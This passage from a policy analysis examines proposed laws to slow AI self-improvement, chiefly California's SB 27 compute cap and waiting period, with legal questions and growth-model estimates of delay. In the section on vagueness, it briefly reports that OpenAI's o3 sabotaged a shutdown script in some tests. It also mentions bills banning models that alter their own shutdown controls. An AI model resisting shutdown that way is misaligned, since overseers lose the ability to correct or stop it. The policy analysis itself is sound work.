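| EU AI Act | In force | Uncertain | Doubtful; they can withdraw a model from the EU market |
| RAISE Act | In force from January 1, 2027 | Yes, for serious incidents | No |
| AB 1 | Bill | Yes | Yes, by emergency order |
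| Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act | Bill | Yes, if the company has a testing agreement | No |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Bill | Unclear | Yes, if the model could cause catastrophic harm |
| White House accord | Voluntary | Yes | No |

### How many models the thresholds cover

The difference between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP is large in practice. Ten thousand Nvidia H200 chips running at 40% of their maximum 8-bit speed would reach the lower threshold in about 15 days and the higher one in almost five months.

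Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) estimated that xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, was the first model in its data to pass 10^26 FLOP. It projected about 30 such models by the start of 2027, with a plausible range of 10 to 80, and more than 200 by the start of 2030. For the lower threshold, Kumar and Manning forecast 103 to 306 models by the end of 2028, roughly twice as many as they expected above 10^26. These are counts of models, and one company may own several.

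Epoch AI's projection counts only notable models that the public knows about, and counts a model and its later variants as one. The true number of models above 10^26 FLOP, including those that companies never reveal, could be considerably higher, but nobody outside the companies can say by how much.

Epoch AI concludes that regulators must either cope with many more models or raise the threshold over time. Raising it could exclude capable models, because better training methods let developers reach the same ability with less computing. LawAI expects models below 10^26 FLOP to surpass today's frontier soon, and notes that public data do not show whether the main model in the Hugging Face break-in was above that threshold. It recommends that a frontier developer report incidents involving any of its general-purpose models, including those still in training. This would cover smaller models at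 companies that have already trained one very large model, but a newcomer that reached the frontier with less computing would still not have to report incidents.

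## Legal limits on using AI to improve AI

California's SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, would cap the share of computing power that the largest developers may use for AI research. It would also make them wait before using a new model in that research. State Senator Josh Becker introduced the bill on December 7, 2026. No law in force in the United States or the EU appears to set either limit.

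As recently as September, the lawmakers behind the frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois asked companies to agree among themselves on a slower pace, with independent verification (Senator Scott Wiener's office, *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact*, 2026). A company that kept to such a pact could fall behind one that didn't, and competitors that jointly restrict their research might face antitrust suits. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher who spoke at the launch of SB 27, said companies neglect basic safety practices because they are "not willing to risk falling behind" (White, *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*). A law that binds all the leading developers at once would remove some of that competitive pressure.

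### What SB 27 would require

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed account of the bill in *Analyzing SB 27*. They write for the AI Futures Project, a non-profit that forecasts AI progress, and have advised the Secure AI Project, one of the bill's sponsors. They want SB 27 to pass but list many faults in it.

The limits apply to a "very large frontier developer", meaning a company that has trained at least one model with more than 10^25 FLOP and has spent over $1 billion in the past 12 months on frontier AI research and development, including computing and staff pay. Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) reports that Becker expects the bill to cover the five fastest-moving laboratories, which he did not name.

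The research compute cap would limit the percentage of a developer's computing that goes to training, experiments and AI research agents, but the bill doesn't yet specify that percentage. Epoch AI has estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on computing in 2024, including about $5 billion on research and training. If that is right, a 50% cap would have cut OpenAI's research compute by 30%, to $3.5 billion, while a 75% cap would have had no effect. OpenAI's share may have changed a lot since then, so legislators need current figures to choose a sensible cap.

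The cap is also a share of the total rather than a fixed amount. If OpenAI had doubled its total to $14 billion under a 50% cap, it could have spent $7 billion on research, more than it spent without a cap. A developer with many customers can therefore keep expanding its research, while one with few customers may have to leave chips idle or find a product to sell. Mowshowitz reports that an OpenAI employee who posts as Roon has mixed feelings about SB 27 because of its fractional compute caps, but supports other provisions.

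The waiting period begins when a developer last changes a model's weights. Until it ends, the developer may only train the model further, evaluate it, serve it to customers, or run it for safety and security. The developer may not use the model internally to automate frontier AI research, or use its output to materially improve the design or training of frontier models. The waiting period applies to models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. The bill also leaves the length of this period blank.

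For example, if a developer finished a model on March 1 and the wait were 90 days, its research agents could start using the model on May 30. If it fine-tuned the model on April 15, the agents could not use the new version until July 14. The rule thus also handles partly trained models, whose weights are still changing. It also gives developers a reason to freeze one version for research instead of updating it every week. During the wait, the agents would continue to run on an older model, so the developer would give up the difference in quality between the two.

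### Dates, powers and penalties

Both limits would start on April 1, 2027. Ordinary California laws take effect the following January, so SB 27 would have to pass as an urgency statute to meet that date, which needs two thirds of both houses. Legislators would also have little time, because California's constitution bars them from acting on a bill for about a month after its introduction unless three quarters of a house agree to waive the rule. Focal News' *California Lawmakers Open Session with Sweeping AI Safety Bills* (2026) reports that Governor Gavin Newsom and his elected successor, Xavier Becerra, both support new AI measures, but that support is not a commitment to sign SB 27.

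The Office of Emergency Services would review the cap and the wait every quarter, according to Focal News. From July 2027, it could also limit the pace of AI progress in other ways or require developers to spend a minimum share of their computing on safety. Mowshowitz thinks these powers may include absolute limits on AI capabilities. Before acting, the office would have to make findings and consider less burdensome options, according to Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*.

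Developers would publish monthly "frontier visibility reports" on how they allocate their computing power and what their models can do. The reports would include surveys of staff on how much AI speeds up their work. But independent verification would begin only on October 1, 2028, 18 months after the cap. Lifland and colleagues note that the regulator would have no power to audit developers before then, so the state would depend on the companies' own figures during the period that the bill's supporters consider most dangerous.

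Only the attorney general could enforce the bill, by seeking court orders and civil fines. The maximum fine is $1 million or a percentage of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is greater, per violation per day. The bill also leaves this percentage blank. At $1 million a day, ignoring a 90-day wait would cost $90 million, which a company that spends over $1 billion a year on research might be willing to pay. At 1% of revenue, a company that earns $20 billion a year would owe $200 million a day, or $18 billion over the 90 days. A court order could matter more than a small fine, since executives who defy a court order risk being held in contempt.

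### How long the wait should be

The most prominent proposal for the length of the legal wait is 60 to 90 days, which Anthropic's chief executive suggests in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). The essay sets out five principles for legislation: a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside companies, and measures to pace the frontier as a whole.

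Anthropic has adopted its own waiting period as an experiment. When a model advances the frontier of capabilities, the company will wait 14 days before using it for research aimed at making future models more capable. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the delay could grow over time and that the company has also pushed back its next model.

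| Proposal | Length of wait | Which models | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 27 | Blank | Above 10^25 FLOP, at very large developers | California's attorney general |
| Amodei's proposal for a law | 60 to 90 days | Frontier models | Government |
| Anthropic's commitment | 14 days | Models that advance the frontier | Anthropic |

Anthropic's two-week wait before using a new model in its research is short enough to overlap with work a developer would do anyway, such as safety tests before release. The Swedish mathematician Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the offer so inadequate that it "very nearly makes me speechless". He assumes, optimistically in his view, that a runaway process would still need six more generations of Claude, so six 14-day waits would total 84 days. The criticism is fair if the wait is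 supposed to control recursive self-improvement by itself. But Anthropic describes it as a first small step, and once a company has worked out how to keep a new model out of its research for two weeks, it could extend the period fairly easily.

A wait may also encourage developers to release models earlier, because under SB 27 a new model can earn money from customers on the day it is finished but can't help with research for weeks or months. Earlier release would narrow the gap between the models the public sees and the ones companies have. It could also mean that a company releases a model before anybody has tested it properly, so the wait would work better alongside the kind of assessment that AB 1 requires.

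### Other ways to limit research

The AI Futures Project has been writing about pacing mechanisms since August. Besides a cap and a waiting period, its options include reserving minimum shares of computing for customers and for safety work, and limiting which models may do AI research.

Requiring developers to reserve a minimum share of their computing for customers is close to capping research, since the reserved computing can't go to experiments. If half of a developer's computing had to serve customers, safety experiments and work on new models would have to share the other half, and the developer might well favor the new models. Adding a safety minimum of, say, 10% would leave at most 40% for making models more capable. The developer and the regulator would still have to agree on what counts as safety work, since a method for finding errors in a model's reasoning, for example, could make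 the model both safer and better at mathematics.

A regulator could instead limit which models may do AI research, for instance by allowing research agents to run only on models below a certain level of ability, however much computing went into them. This fixed ceiling would stop the agents from improving until somebody raised it, whereas a waiting period only delays each new model, so the agents keep improving some months behind the frontier. The ceiling would require a reliable test of research ability, and developers would have an incentive to make their models look weaker on the test than they are.

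### Licences and bans

Representative Ro Khanna's planned Human Control Over AI Act would ban recursively self-improving models. It would also ban any model that, without human involvement, alters its main goals or the controls for containing it and shutting it down. Stan (2026), in *'Civilizational extinction risk': Khanna's Human Control Over AI Act*, reports that the ban would last until federal safeguards exist and a new agency approves the activity.

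The agency would also license the training and deployment of frontier models, and independent auditors inside each laboratory would report directly to it. Developers would have to persuade the agency before starting, whereas under SB 27 they may proceed within the limits unless the regulator changes them. An understaffed agency would therefore slow research under Khanna's plan, but under SB 27 it would probably just miss violations.

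Khanna would also make individuals criminally liable, so employees could be prosecuted for disabling safeguards, kill switches or activity logs, or for knowingly deploying an unauthorised system. An engineer under pressure to meet a deadline may take the risk of prosecution more seriously than a fine on the company. But engineers often have to switch off a safeguard to test it, so the law would need an exception for authorised tests.

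The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, goes further. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders's office, describes a permanent ban on systems that surpass human intelligence, could overthrow governments, or have dangerous abilities such as subverting shutdown commands. The bill would also pause all advanced AI development until a new cabinet-level agency had written safety rules and set up a process for reviewing models. Individuals could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies a "corporate death penalty", which presumably means dissolution. The sponsors announced the plan on September 3 and unveiled the bill on September 23 (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*).

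The pause could be long even if Congress intends it to be temporary. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, for comparison, opened a year after Congress created it in 2010 and issued its main mortgage rules in January 2013. Congress could shorten the pause by writing interim rules into the bill or by using an existing agency.

In California, a bill from State Senator Jerry McNerney would temporarily pause the development of recursive self-improvement, according to Focal News' *California Lawmakers Move to Curb Self-Improving AI with New Oversight Bills* (2026). KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) also describes a temporary moratorium. The bill is probably SB 11, which Mowshowitz describes as an outright moratorium. SB 11 may make SB 27 easier to support for legislators who find a complete pause too drastic.

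### What counts as self-improvement

Both narrow and broad definitions of a ban on using AI to improve AI cause problems. If a law banned only what Anthropic calls "full recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems design their own successors, a company could have one employee approve each step and argue that the process was not fully automated. The employee might approve a thousand steps a day without understanding most of them.

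A law banning any use of AI to improve AI would stop nearly all current AI research. By June, Claude accounted for more than 80% of code contributions at Anthropic, according to Quartz (2026). Programmers were using AI to complete lines of code years before agents could run experiments.

SB 27 mostly avoids the phrase by regulating things that are easier to observe, namely where the computing goes and which model does the work. Its wording still leaves room for argument. Here is how the wait would probably apply to some ordinary uses of a new model, judging by Lifland and colleagues' summary of the bill:

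| What the developer does with the new model during the wait | Probable result |
|---|---|
| Trains it further | Allowed, but the wait starts again |
| Sells access to it, even to AI researchers | Allowed |
| Has it look for security holes in the company's network | Allowed |
| Has it write code for the next model's training run | Forbidden |
| Has it write practice problems for the next model | Forbidden if they materially improve training |
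| Has it summarise new AI papers for staff | Unclear |
| Has it develop a safety technique that also improves training | Unclear |

Lifland and colleagues think the definition is good but somewhat vague, and may need to be more specific to be enforceable. The regulator could publish a list of permitted uses and answer questions in advance, as tax authorities do. It could also require developers to block research staff from the new model by default and to record every exception for investigators to check.

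Vagueness is a more serious problem in the federal proposals because they carry prison sentences. Under the US Constitution, a criminal law must define an offence clearly enough for people to know what it prohibits. The phrase "surpass human intelligence" is hard to apply to a model that can prove theorems no mathematician could but makes mistakes a child wouldn't. The part about shutdown commands is clearer, though it might cover existing systems. In 2025 Palisade Research, one of the groups Khanna consulted, reported that OpenAI's o3 model had sabotaged a shutdown script in some of its tests.

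### Research with smaller models

Lifland and colleagues object to SB 27 mainly because its limits cover only models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. During the wait, a developer could do research with smaller, newer models instead of its largest ones. Lifland and colleagues think training methods improve so quickly that a new model below the threshold can probably already outperform a larger one that is several months old.

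The threshold leaves plenty of room for this. Ten thousand H200s take about 15 days to reach 10^25 FLOP, so a developer with that many could stop after 14 days with a model that has no waiting period, and then train another. Distilling a larger model's abilities into it would improve it further. Using a model still in its waiting period to generate the training data for this is not permitted, but the developer could use an older model as the teacher.

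The same gap may affect the cap and even who is covered. The $1 billion test counts only spending on models above 10^25 FLOP, so a developer that spent $900 million on such models and $4 billion on smaller ones would apparently not be a very large frontier developer.

The simplest response is to remove the exemption, as Lifland and colleagues recommend, or at least to revise it. Some threshold is reasonable, because a spam filter doesn't need a waiting period. But the exemption could depend on what a model does instead of its size. The waiting period could apply to any model that a covered developer uses to design experiments or write training code, regardless of how much computing went into the model. The spending test could likewise count all AI research. This would add some paperwork for small models, but only at a handful of very rich companies.

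### Research by other companies

A developer may serve a new model to customers during the wait, and some of those customers do AI research. A start-up could rent the model on the day it is released, use it to find a better training method, and sell the method back to the developer. The start-up's work would not count towards the developer's cap either. Lifland and colleagues worry mainly about the results returning to the frontier developers.

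SB 27 may partly cover this already, because it restricts a developer's use of what the new model generates. If the start-up's method came directly from the model, a developer that adopted it might break the rule. But the developer could say it didn't know how the start-up had found the method, and tracing an idea through two companies is much harder than tracing a file.

Legislators could treat research that a developer commissions, funds or buys as the developer's own. Developers also have some control over their customers, since their terms already forbid using the models to build competing ones. A company that enforces those terms against rivals but makes an exception for a friendly start-up would have trouble claiming ignorance of the start-up's work. None of this would stop a start-up from publishing its method, and a law that did would be hard to justify.

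### Measuring research compute

SB 27 measures computing in operations and lets each developer choose how to count them. Lifland and colleagues warn that a developer could choose a counting method, and assign chips to tasks, to minimize the reported share of its computing that goes to research.

The choice of how to measure computing can make a large difference. An H200 can perform about 989 trillion operations a second with 16-bit numbers and twice as many with 8-bit numbers. If a developer uses half its H200s for research at 16 bits and the other half to serve customers at 8 bits, research takes 50% of its computing measured in chips. Measured in each chip's maximum operations at the precision it uses, research takes only a third, so the developer could meet a 40% cap on research without reassigning any chips.

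A developer with several kinds of chip can run research agents on those with fast memory and modest calculating speed. Running a model for agents often depends more on memory speed than on calculating speed, so these chips can support many agents while adding few operations to the total. A competitor with only one kind of chip can't do this, which makes the rule unfair as well as easy to game.

The state could prescribe a single method for measuring research compute. Export law already has a formula, total processing performance, that multiplies a chip's speed by the bit length and so gives the H200 the same score at 8 bits as at 16. If developers multiplied that score by the hours each chip spent on research, changing the precision would no longer alter the result. The formula does not account for memory, so some problems would remain. Some work is also hard to classify in any unit. For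 instance, if a developer trains its next model on conversations with customers, the same computation both served a customer and produced research data.

### Too weak or too strict

Supporters of SB 27 mostly worry that it will do too little, too late. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, has a median forecast of May 2027 for the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher, a month after the limits would start. Lifland and colleagues give later dates in 2027. Thomas Woodside, co-founder of the Secure AI Project, wrote in a social media post reported by Newsweek that full recursive self-improvement might begin in 2027, though he was very uncertain. Supporters also fear that legislators will fill in the bill's blanks with lenient numbers.

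Häggström would reject even a speed limit with strict numbers. He compares AI development to driving near the Grand Canyon in thick fog, where slowing down is not enough and the driver has to stop. The comparison works if nobody can tell how close the edge is, but is weaker if a slower pace gives researchers time to find out. The two sides mainly disagree about whether it would.

Amodei considers a pause both infeasible and undesirable. He argues in his essay that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that AI will bring great benefits, and that companies can build it safely. In June, however, Anthropic had argued that the world would benefit from being able to slow or temporarily halt frontier development, according to Quartz. The two positions are compatible, since one can want the ability to pause without wanting to pause now, but someone has to create that ability first.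 SB 27's quarterly reviews would be a modest version of it.

Others worry that the state will manage the limits badly. For this reason, Mowshowitz would not have endorsed such a bill a year ago, and endorses one now only because recursive self-improvement seems so close. A mistaken limit could waste a lot of computing, and companies would lobby over every quarterly change. SB 27 would do little direct harm to research outside AI, because a drug company could still use a new model on the day it came out. The bill would mainly delay the benefits of later models.

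The bill's cap and wait bind only the largest companies and would help smaller competitors catch up, so any criticism that the bill is a gift to the largest companies seems wrong, at least for these two provisions. Employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind have nonetheless praised the bill publicly, which suggests that some people there would welcome a limit on both their rivals and themselves.

### Who has the power to set the limits

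A federal agency could not simply impose a research compute cap under its existing powers. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court held that an agency needs clear permission from Congress for decisions of great economic and political significance. In *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), it ruled that courts should no longer defer to agencies' readings of unclear statutes. Khanna's licensing agency would therefore need a detailed law, and its ban would be safer from legal challenge if Congress wrote the main definitions.

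These decisions do not govern Californian agencies, and SB 27 expressly gives the Office of Emergency Services its powers. But California has its own limit on delegation. In *Kugler v. Yocum* (1968), the state's supreme court required the legislature to settle fundamental policy itself and provide safeguards against abuse when it delegates the rest. If legislators fill in the first cap and waiting period, and say what should make the office raise or lower them, the bill should be fairly safe. If they leave the figures entirely to the office, developers would have a better case against it. The duty to make findings and consider milder options also helps the bill, though it gives companies more to dispute in court.

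Quarterly changes would be hard to make under California's usual procedure for regulations. An agency must normally allow 45 days for public comment, and the Office of Administrative Law then has 30 working days to review the regulation. Together these steps take almost a quarter, not counting the time needed to draft the rule or answer comments. Emergency regulations are much faster but expire after 180 days unless the agency extends them or makes them permanent. Legislators could also exempt the quarterly changes from the procedure. The Office of Emergency Services would also need new staff, because it mostly prepares for and responds to disasters such as wildfires and earthquakes.

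It is also unclear whether California may limit work in data centres in Texas or Tennessee. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court upheld a Californian law that bans the sale of pork from tightly confined pigs, although most of the farms are in other states. It rejected the argument that large effects in other states generally make a state law invalid. SB 27 also treats Californian and outside companies alike, which makes it easier to defend. A developer could still argue that the burden on interstate commerce far exceeds the benefit to California, especially if the limits covered a company with few employees in the state.

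### Whether Congress could override California

The draft Great American AI Act would preempt, or override, certain state laws for three years, and SB 27 is almost exactly the kind of law it covers. If enacted, it could suspend SB 27's cap and wait during the years when they might matter most. The next Congress, which could take up the draft, begins on January 3.

Earlier attempts to block state AI laws have failed. In July 2025 the Senate removed a ban on such laws from President Trump's tax and spending bill. Wu (2025) reports in *Craft Congress-Proof AI Law, State Senator Says* that a week later McNerney, who has now proposed the Californian moratorium, warned that the ban could return in other forms. That December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't cancel a state law by itself, so the task force would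 have to persuade a judge that the law conflicts with a federal statute or the Constitution.

McNerney wanted California to write laws that could survive such a ban. General rules on negligence or consumer protection might survive because they don't single out AI, but a cap on research compute would be hard to write as a general rule. California could instead have state agencies buy AI only from developers that comply with the cap. A state has more freedom when it acts as a customer, but a developer might prefer to lose those sales.

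Supporters of preemption also point to the growing number of different rules. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* warns that five or ten more state definitions would make compliance increasingly complicated. Its example is a Michigan bill that covers companies based on their spending rather than their training compute. California could soon have several definitions itself, since SB 53, AB 1 and SB 27 each cover a different set of companies. The largest developers can afford lawyers to sort this out, but conflicting limits on research would be harder to handle because a company can't easily run one experiment at two different speeds.

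### Free speech

The First Amendment protects much of what AI researchers do. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a case about encryption software, a federal appeals court held that source code is protected speech. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the Supreme Court described creating and disseminating information as speech. A law forbidding researchers to publish a better training method would therefore be very hard to defend. Courts are especially suspicious of orders that stop publication in advance.

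SB 27 limits how a company uses its chips but leaves it free to publish what it learns. California would argue that the law regulates conduct and affects speech only incidentally. Under *United States v. O'Brien* (1968), courts can uphold such a law if it serves an important interest unrelated to suppressing expression and restricts no more speech than necessary. Preventing a loss of control over AI is an important interest. A developer would probably reply that the cap singles out research, because it allows a computation for a customer but forbids the same computation for an experiment. But that distinction depends on the purpose of the work, not on any opinion the company wants to express.

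The Supreme Court has never directly decided whether the Constitution protects a right to conduct experiments. Governments already restrict research on dangerous pathogens and human subjects because of the physical risks. Limits on AI research are less familiar because the experiments consist of code and data. A court might find the comparison with pathogen and human-subject research less convincing if the state couldn't explain how a particular limit reduces the danger. A temporary, adjustable cap with published findings should be easier to defend than a permanent ban on a broad class of research.

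The monthly reports raise a separate problem because the First Amendment also limits what the government can make people say. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit ruled against parts of a California law that required social media companies to report how they define and handle categories such as hate speech. Under *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), states have more freedom to require businesses to disclose plain facts about their services. The share of computing that goes to research looks like such a fact. A developer could more easily challenge a requirement to report judgements about how dangerous a model is, and might raise the same objection to publishing its staff's opinions on how much AI speeds up their work. If a court agreed, legislators could have companies send those parts of the reports to the regulator in confidence, which would weaken the objection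 but might not remove it.

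## How much the restrictions would slow recursive self-improvement

The effect of SB 27 depends mainly on the research compute cap and the length of the waiting period, both of which the bill leaves blank. Researchers have begun to estimate such effects with growth models, which economists developed to explain how research raises a country's productivity. Several inputs to these models are guesses, but the models can still help distinguish a restriction that would delay a developer by years from one that would delay it by weeks.

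### The growth model

Research effort is the combined work of human researchers, AI agents and experiments. It raises software efficiency, but the easiest improvements come first, so each further gain takes more work:

**growth rate of software efficiency = research effort ÷ (software efficiency)^b**

The number b measures how fast new ideas get harder to find. If b is 0, they never get harder to find. If b is 1, doubling the efficiency of a developer's software halves the percentage gain that the same effort produces.

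Better software makes training more productive. The models measure a system's capability by its effective training compute, which counts each operation according to how efficient the software was when the developer used it:

**effective compute added each day = training compute used that day × software efficiency that day**

A better training method discovered in May raises the value of every chip-hour from then on, but it doesn't improve a training run that ended in April.

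The loop closes when the more capable model works as a research agent and adds to research effort. If b is 1 and software efficiency doubles, effort must also double to maintain the same growth rate. Progress speeds up, even with the same chips and staff, if the better agents more than double effort, and gradually slows if they less than double it.

### A tenfold cut in computing

Suppose a regulator cuts a developer's research compute to a tenth of its current level and holds it there, with equal cuts to experiments, agents and training. The baseline is the same developer keeping all its chips but getting no more.

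At first, capability grows only a tenth as fast, because the developer trains with a tenth of the computing. Its software is still improving faster than that, however, so each day of training adds proportionally more to what the developer already has. The pace recovers until capability and software efficiency grow at the same rate. From then on:

**capability = training compute × software efficiency ÷ growth rate**

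Let k be the factor by which computing falls, m the factor by which research effort falls, and N the factor by which progress slows. To reach the same capability with k times less computing while growing N times more slowly, the restricted developer needs software that is k/N times as efficient. Its ideas are therefore harder to find by a factor of (k/N)^b, and it has m times less effort to find them with. So N = m × (k/N)^b, which gives:

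**N = (m × k^b)^(1/(1+b))**

If computing falls tenfold, effort falls fourfold and b is 1, N is the square root of 40, or about 6.3. The fourfold figure is an assumption, but effort should fall by less than computing because the human researchers are still there and can choose the remaining experiments more carefully. The formula also gives sensible results at the extremes. If ideas never get harder, progress slows only fourfold, as much as effort does. If they get harder extremely fast, better software can't make up for the lost chips and progress slows by the full factor of ten.

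Simulations with a modified version of the AI Futures Project's takeoff model give a median slowdown of about 6, with an 80% range from 3.5 to 8. The simulations use much the same equations as the estimate they agree with, so the agreement mainly confirms the algebra. The slowdown depends little on when the cut comes. It is about 5 if the cut comes two years before AI can fully automate coding, and between 5.2 and 6 if the cut comes at various later levels of capability.

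Most of the remaining uncertainty is about the current rate of software progress. Another important input is how strongly that progress depends on computing for experiments, which was estimated from a poll of AI researchers. The model also treats all training as one continuous run, but developers sometimes start again with a new design. Restarting takes much longer with few chips, so the real slowdown could be somewhat larger.

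Earlier takeoff models apply today's software efficiency to all the computing a developer has ever used for training, which makes a sudden cut in computing hard to represent. If the modeller cuts the accumulated total tenfold, the developer's existing AI system immediately gets worse in the simulation, even though the developer still has the weights. If the modeller cuts only new computing, every new algorithm is still treated as improving training runs that ended years ago, without any further computing, and the estimated slowdown is a factor of two or less.

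### From a tenfold cut to a percentage cap

A legal cap would probably be much milder than a tenfold cut. On Epoch AI's 2024 figures for OpenAI, limiting research to 50% of the company's compute would have cut research compute by 30%. If effort responds to compute as it does in the tenfold example, N is about 1.33, so a year's progress would take 16 months. A tenfold cut would have required a cap of about 7%.

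These figures assume that computing stops growing, but SB 27 would cap only a share of it, and the total could keep rising. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an Epoch AI estimate that the world's AI computing capacity doubles about every seven months. If a developer's computing keeps growing at that rate, losing 30% of its research compute would leave it with as much as it had about 3.6 months earlier. Its software and models would be better than they were then, so the cap would delay it by at most about 3.6 months. A tenfold cut would delay it by at most about 23 months.

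A constant cap would therefore delay recursive self-improvement by a limited time without permanently slowing its pace. Lifland and colleagues think SB 27 as a whole might cause a delay of, "quite optimistically, a year or so". For the cap alone to cause a year's delay, it would have to cut research compute by a factor of at least 3.3. On OpenAI's 2024 figures, that means a cap of about 22%, which is far stricter than 50%. The cap would have to be even stricter for a developer whose compute grows faster than the world's.

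If AI takes over research and progress becomes very fast, chip supplies will hardly grow during the takeoff, so the slowdown factor becomes the better measure of the restrictions' effect. A takeoff that would have lasted three months would last four months with a 30% cut in compute and about 19 months with a tenfold cut.

### Why a waiting period buys only months

*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) tests Amodei's proposed waiting period in the AI Futures Project's latest takeoff model. In the model, a 60-day wait delays artificial superintelligence (ASI) by 126 days, and the 14-day wait that Anthropic has adopted delays it by 37 days.

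The effect is small because during the wait the agents use an older model that is only slightly worse than the new one. Häggström adds six 14-day waits to get a total of 84 days, which implicitly counts each wait as completely lost time.

A rough calculation shows where delays of this size come from. Suppose AI does the research and its speed depends on the model the agents use. With a 60-day wait, research always runs at the speed that a 60-day-old model allows. If models improve slowly, the difference is negligible, but if research is getting faster every week, the old model holds it back noticeably. Adding up these losses over the whole takeoff gives approximately:

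**delay = length of the wait × natural logarithm of the total speed-up**

If research becomes ten times faster between today and superintelligence, the logarithm is 2.3. A 60-day wait then delays superintelligence by 138 days and a 14-day wait by 32, fairly close to the simulated results. The rule is an approximation and overstates the effect of long waits, but it explains why a 60-day wait can delay superintelligence by more than 60 days without delaying it by years.

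*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives median estimates of the delay to earlier milestones. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. A 14-day wait would delay the first milestone by about two weeks and the second by about four. The delay is longer for the second milestone because research has sped up more by then.

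Lifland generously assumes that the longer wait starts in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement to an AI model. A law that took effect in April, or covered only major new models, would achieve less. The estimates are also very uncertain. Gould and Bostock used the same group's model, so their similar results do not confirm that the model is right.

Amodei has argued that if pacing gave developers "even an extra year or two", they could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. Gould and Bostock object that the proposed waits would not provide that much time. By the rule above, if research becomes ten times faster, a one-year delay would require a wait of more than five months. Lifland would also like a longer wait, and thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development.

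Pausing only the largest training runs slows progress even less. Lifland estimates that a six-week pause in pre-training, with other research continuing, would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though he thinks the model slightly understates the effect. The developer can spend the six weeks improving its methods and existing models, and then start a better run.

Lifland and colleagues think a cap on computing and a wait combine well because they work at different times. The cap slows progress immediately, since developers already depend heavily on computing for experiments and training. The wait does little while agents are improving slowly, but matters more once they do most of the research and each new model speeds up that research considerably.

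### Whether AI researchers can replace experiments

The effect of a compute cap depends partly on whether agents can compensate for a shortage of chips by reasoning more. They might plan experiments more carefully, run smaller ones or predict some results without running anything. But they might also produce excellent ideas and lack the compute to test them. Economists use the elasticity of substitution to measure how easily one input can replace another. If it is above 1, extra reasoning can largely make up for missing compute. If it is below 1, the scarcer input limits progress however much a developer has of the other.

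The table is an illustration. It uses a standard formula to combine thinking and experiments, with equal weight on each. The last column applies the slowdown formula with b equal to 1 and training compute also cut tenfold.

| Elasticity | Research effort with 100 times more thinking | Research effort with a tenth of the experiment compute | Slowdown of progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times higher | 5.5 times lower | 7.4 times |
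| 1 | 10 times higher | 3.2 times lower | 5.6 times |
| 2 | 30 times higher | 2.3 times lower | 4.8 times |

The elasticity greatly affects what a hundred times more AI researchers could achieve. It only moderately changes the effect of a tenfold cut in compute, because the developer also loses training compute, which better ideas only partly replace. The table assumes that the amount of thinking stays fixed when experiment compute falls, but a research compute cap would probably also reduce the number of agents, which would lower research effort further.

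Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used spending by OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024 to estimate the elasticity of substitution between computing and researchers' labor. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages in those years, and the companies bought much more of it per employee, as expected if they could easily replace labor with computing. The estimated elasticity was 2.58.

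The second estimate counts experiments near the scale of the best current models instead of raw computing. Each operation became cheaper, but the models grew so fast that a near-frontier experiment became more expensive relative to a researcher's wage. By this measure, companies spent a growing share of their money on experiments even as these became relatively more expensive, which suggests that they couldn't do without them. The estimated elasticity was −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the theory, but the result is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

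These opposite answers come from the same 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. Epoch AI later estimated that about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute that year went to experiments and 10% to final training runs, a ratio of nine to one instead of the assumed one to three.

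Using the wrong ratio would matter little if the true ratio had stayed constant, because the error would shift every observation equally. But the assumption also means that the number of near-frontier experiments a company could run never changed, which is a strange basis for estimating how much such experiments matter. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this estimate in particular could be badly wrong. The data seem too weak to show which of the two results is right.

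The elasticity of substitution between compute and research labor matters most for whether software progress could become runaway on a fixed stock of chips. With an elasticity below 1, new ideas would have to get so much easier to find as software improves that human researchers alone could start runaway progress. Whitfill and Wu find this fairly implausible. With an elasticity above 1, runaway progress becomes possible if the returns to research are high enough.

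### Whether progress would accelerate by itself

Two papers from autumn 2026 examine how close recursive self-improvement is to sustaining its own acceleration without more chips or researchers. If it can already do so, freezing the amount of computing power would slow progress but not stop it from accelerating later. If it can't, progress would gradually slow under a freeze, and a law limiting growth in computing power would be more effective.

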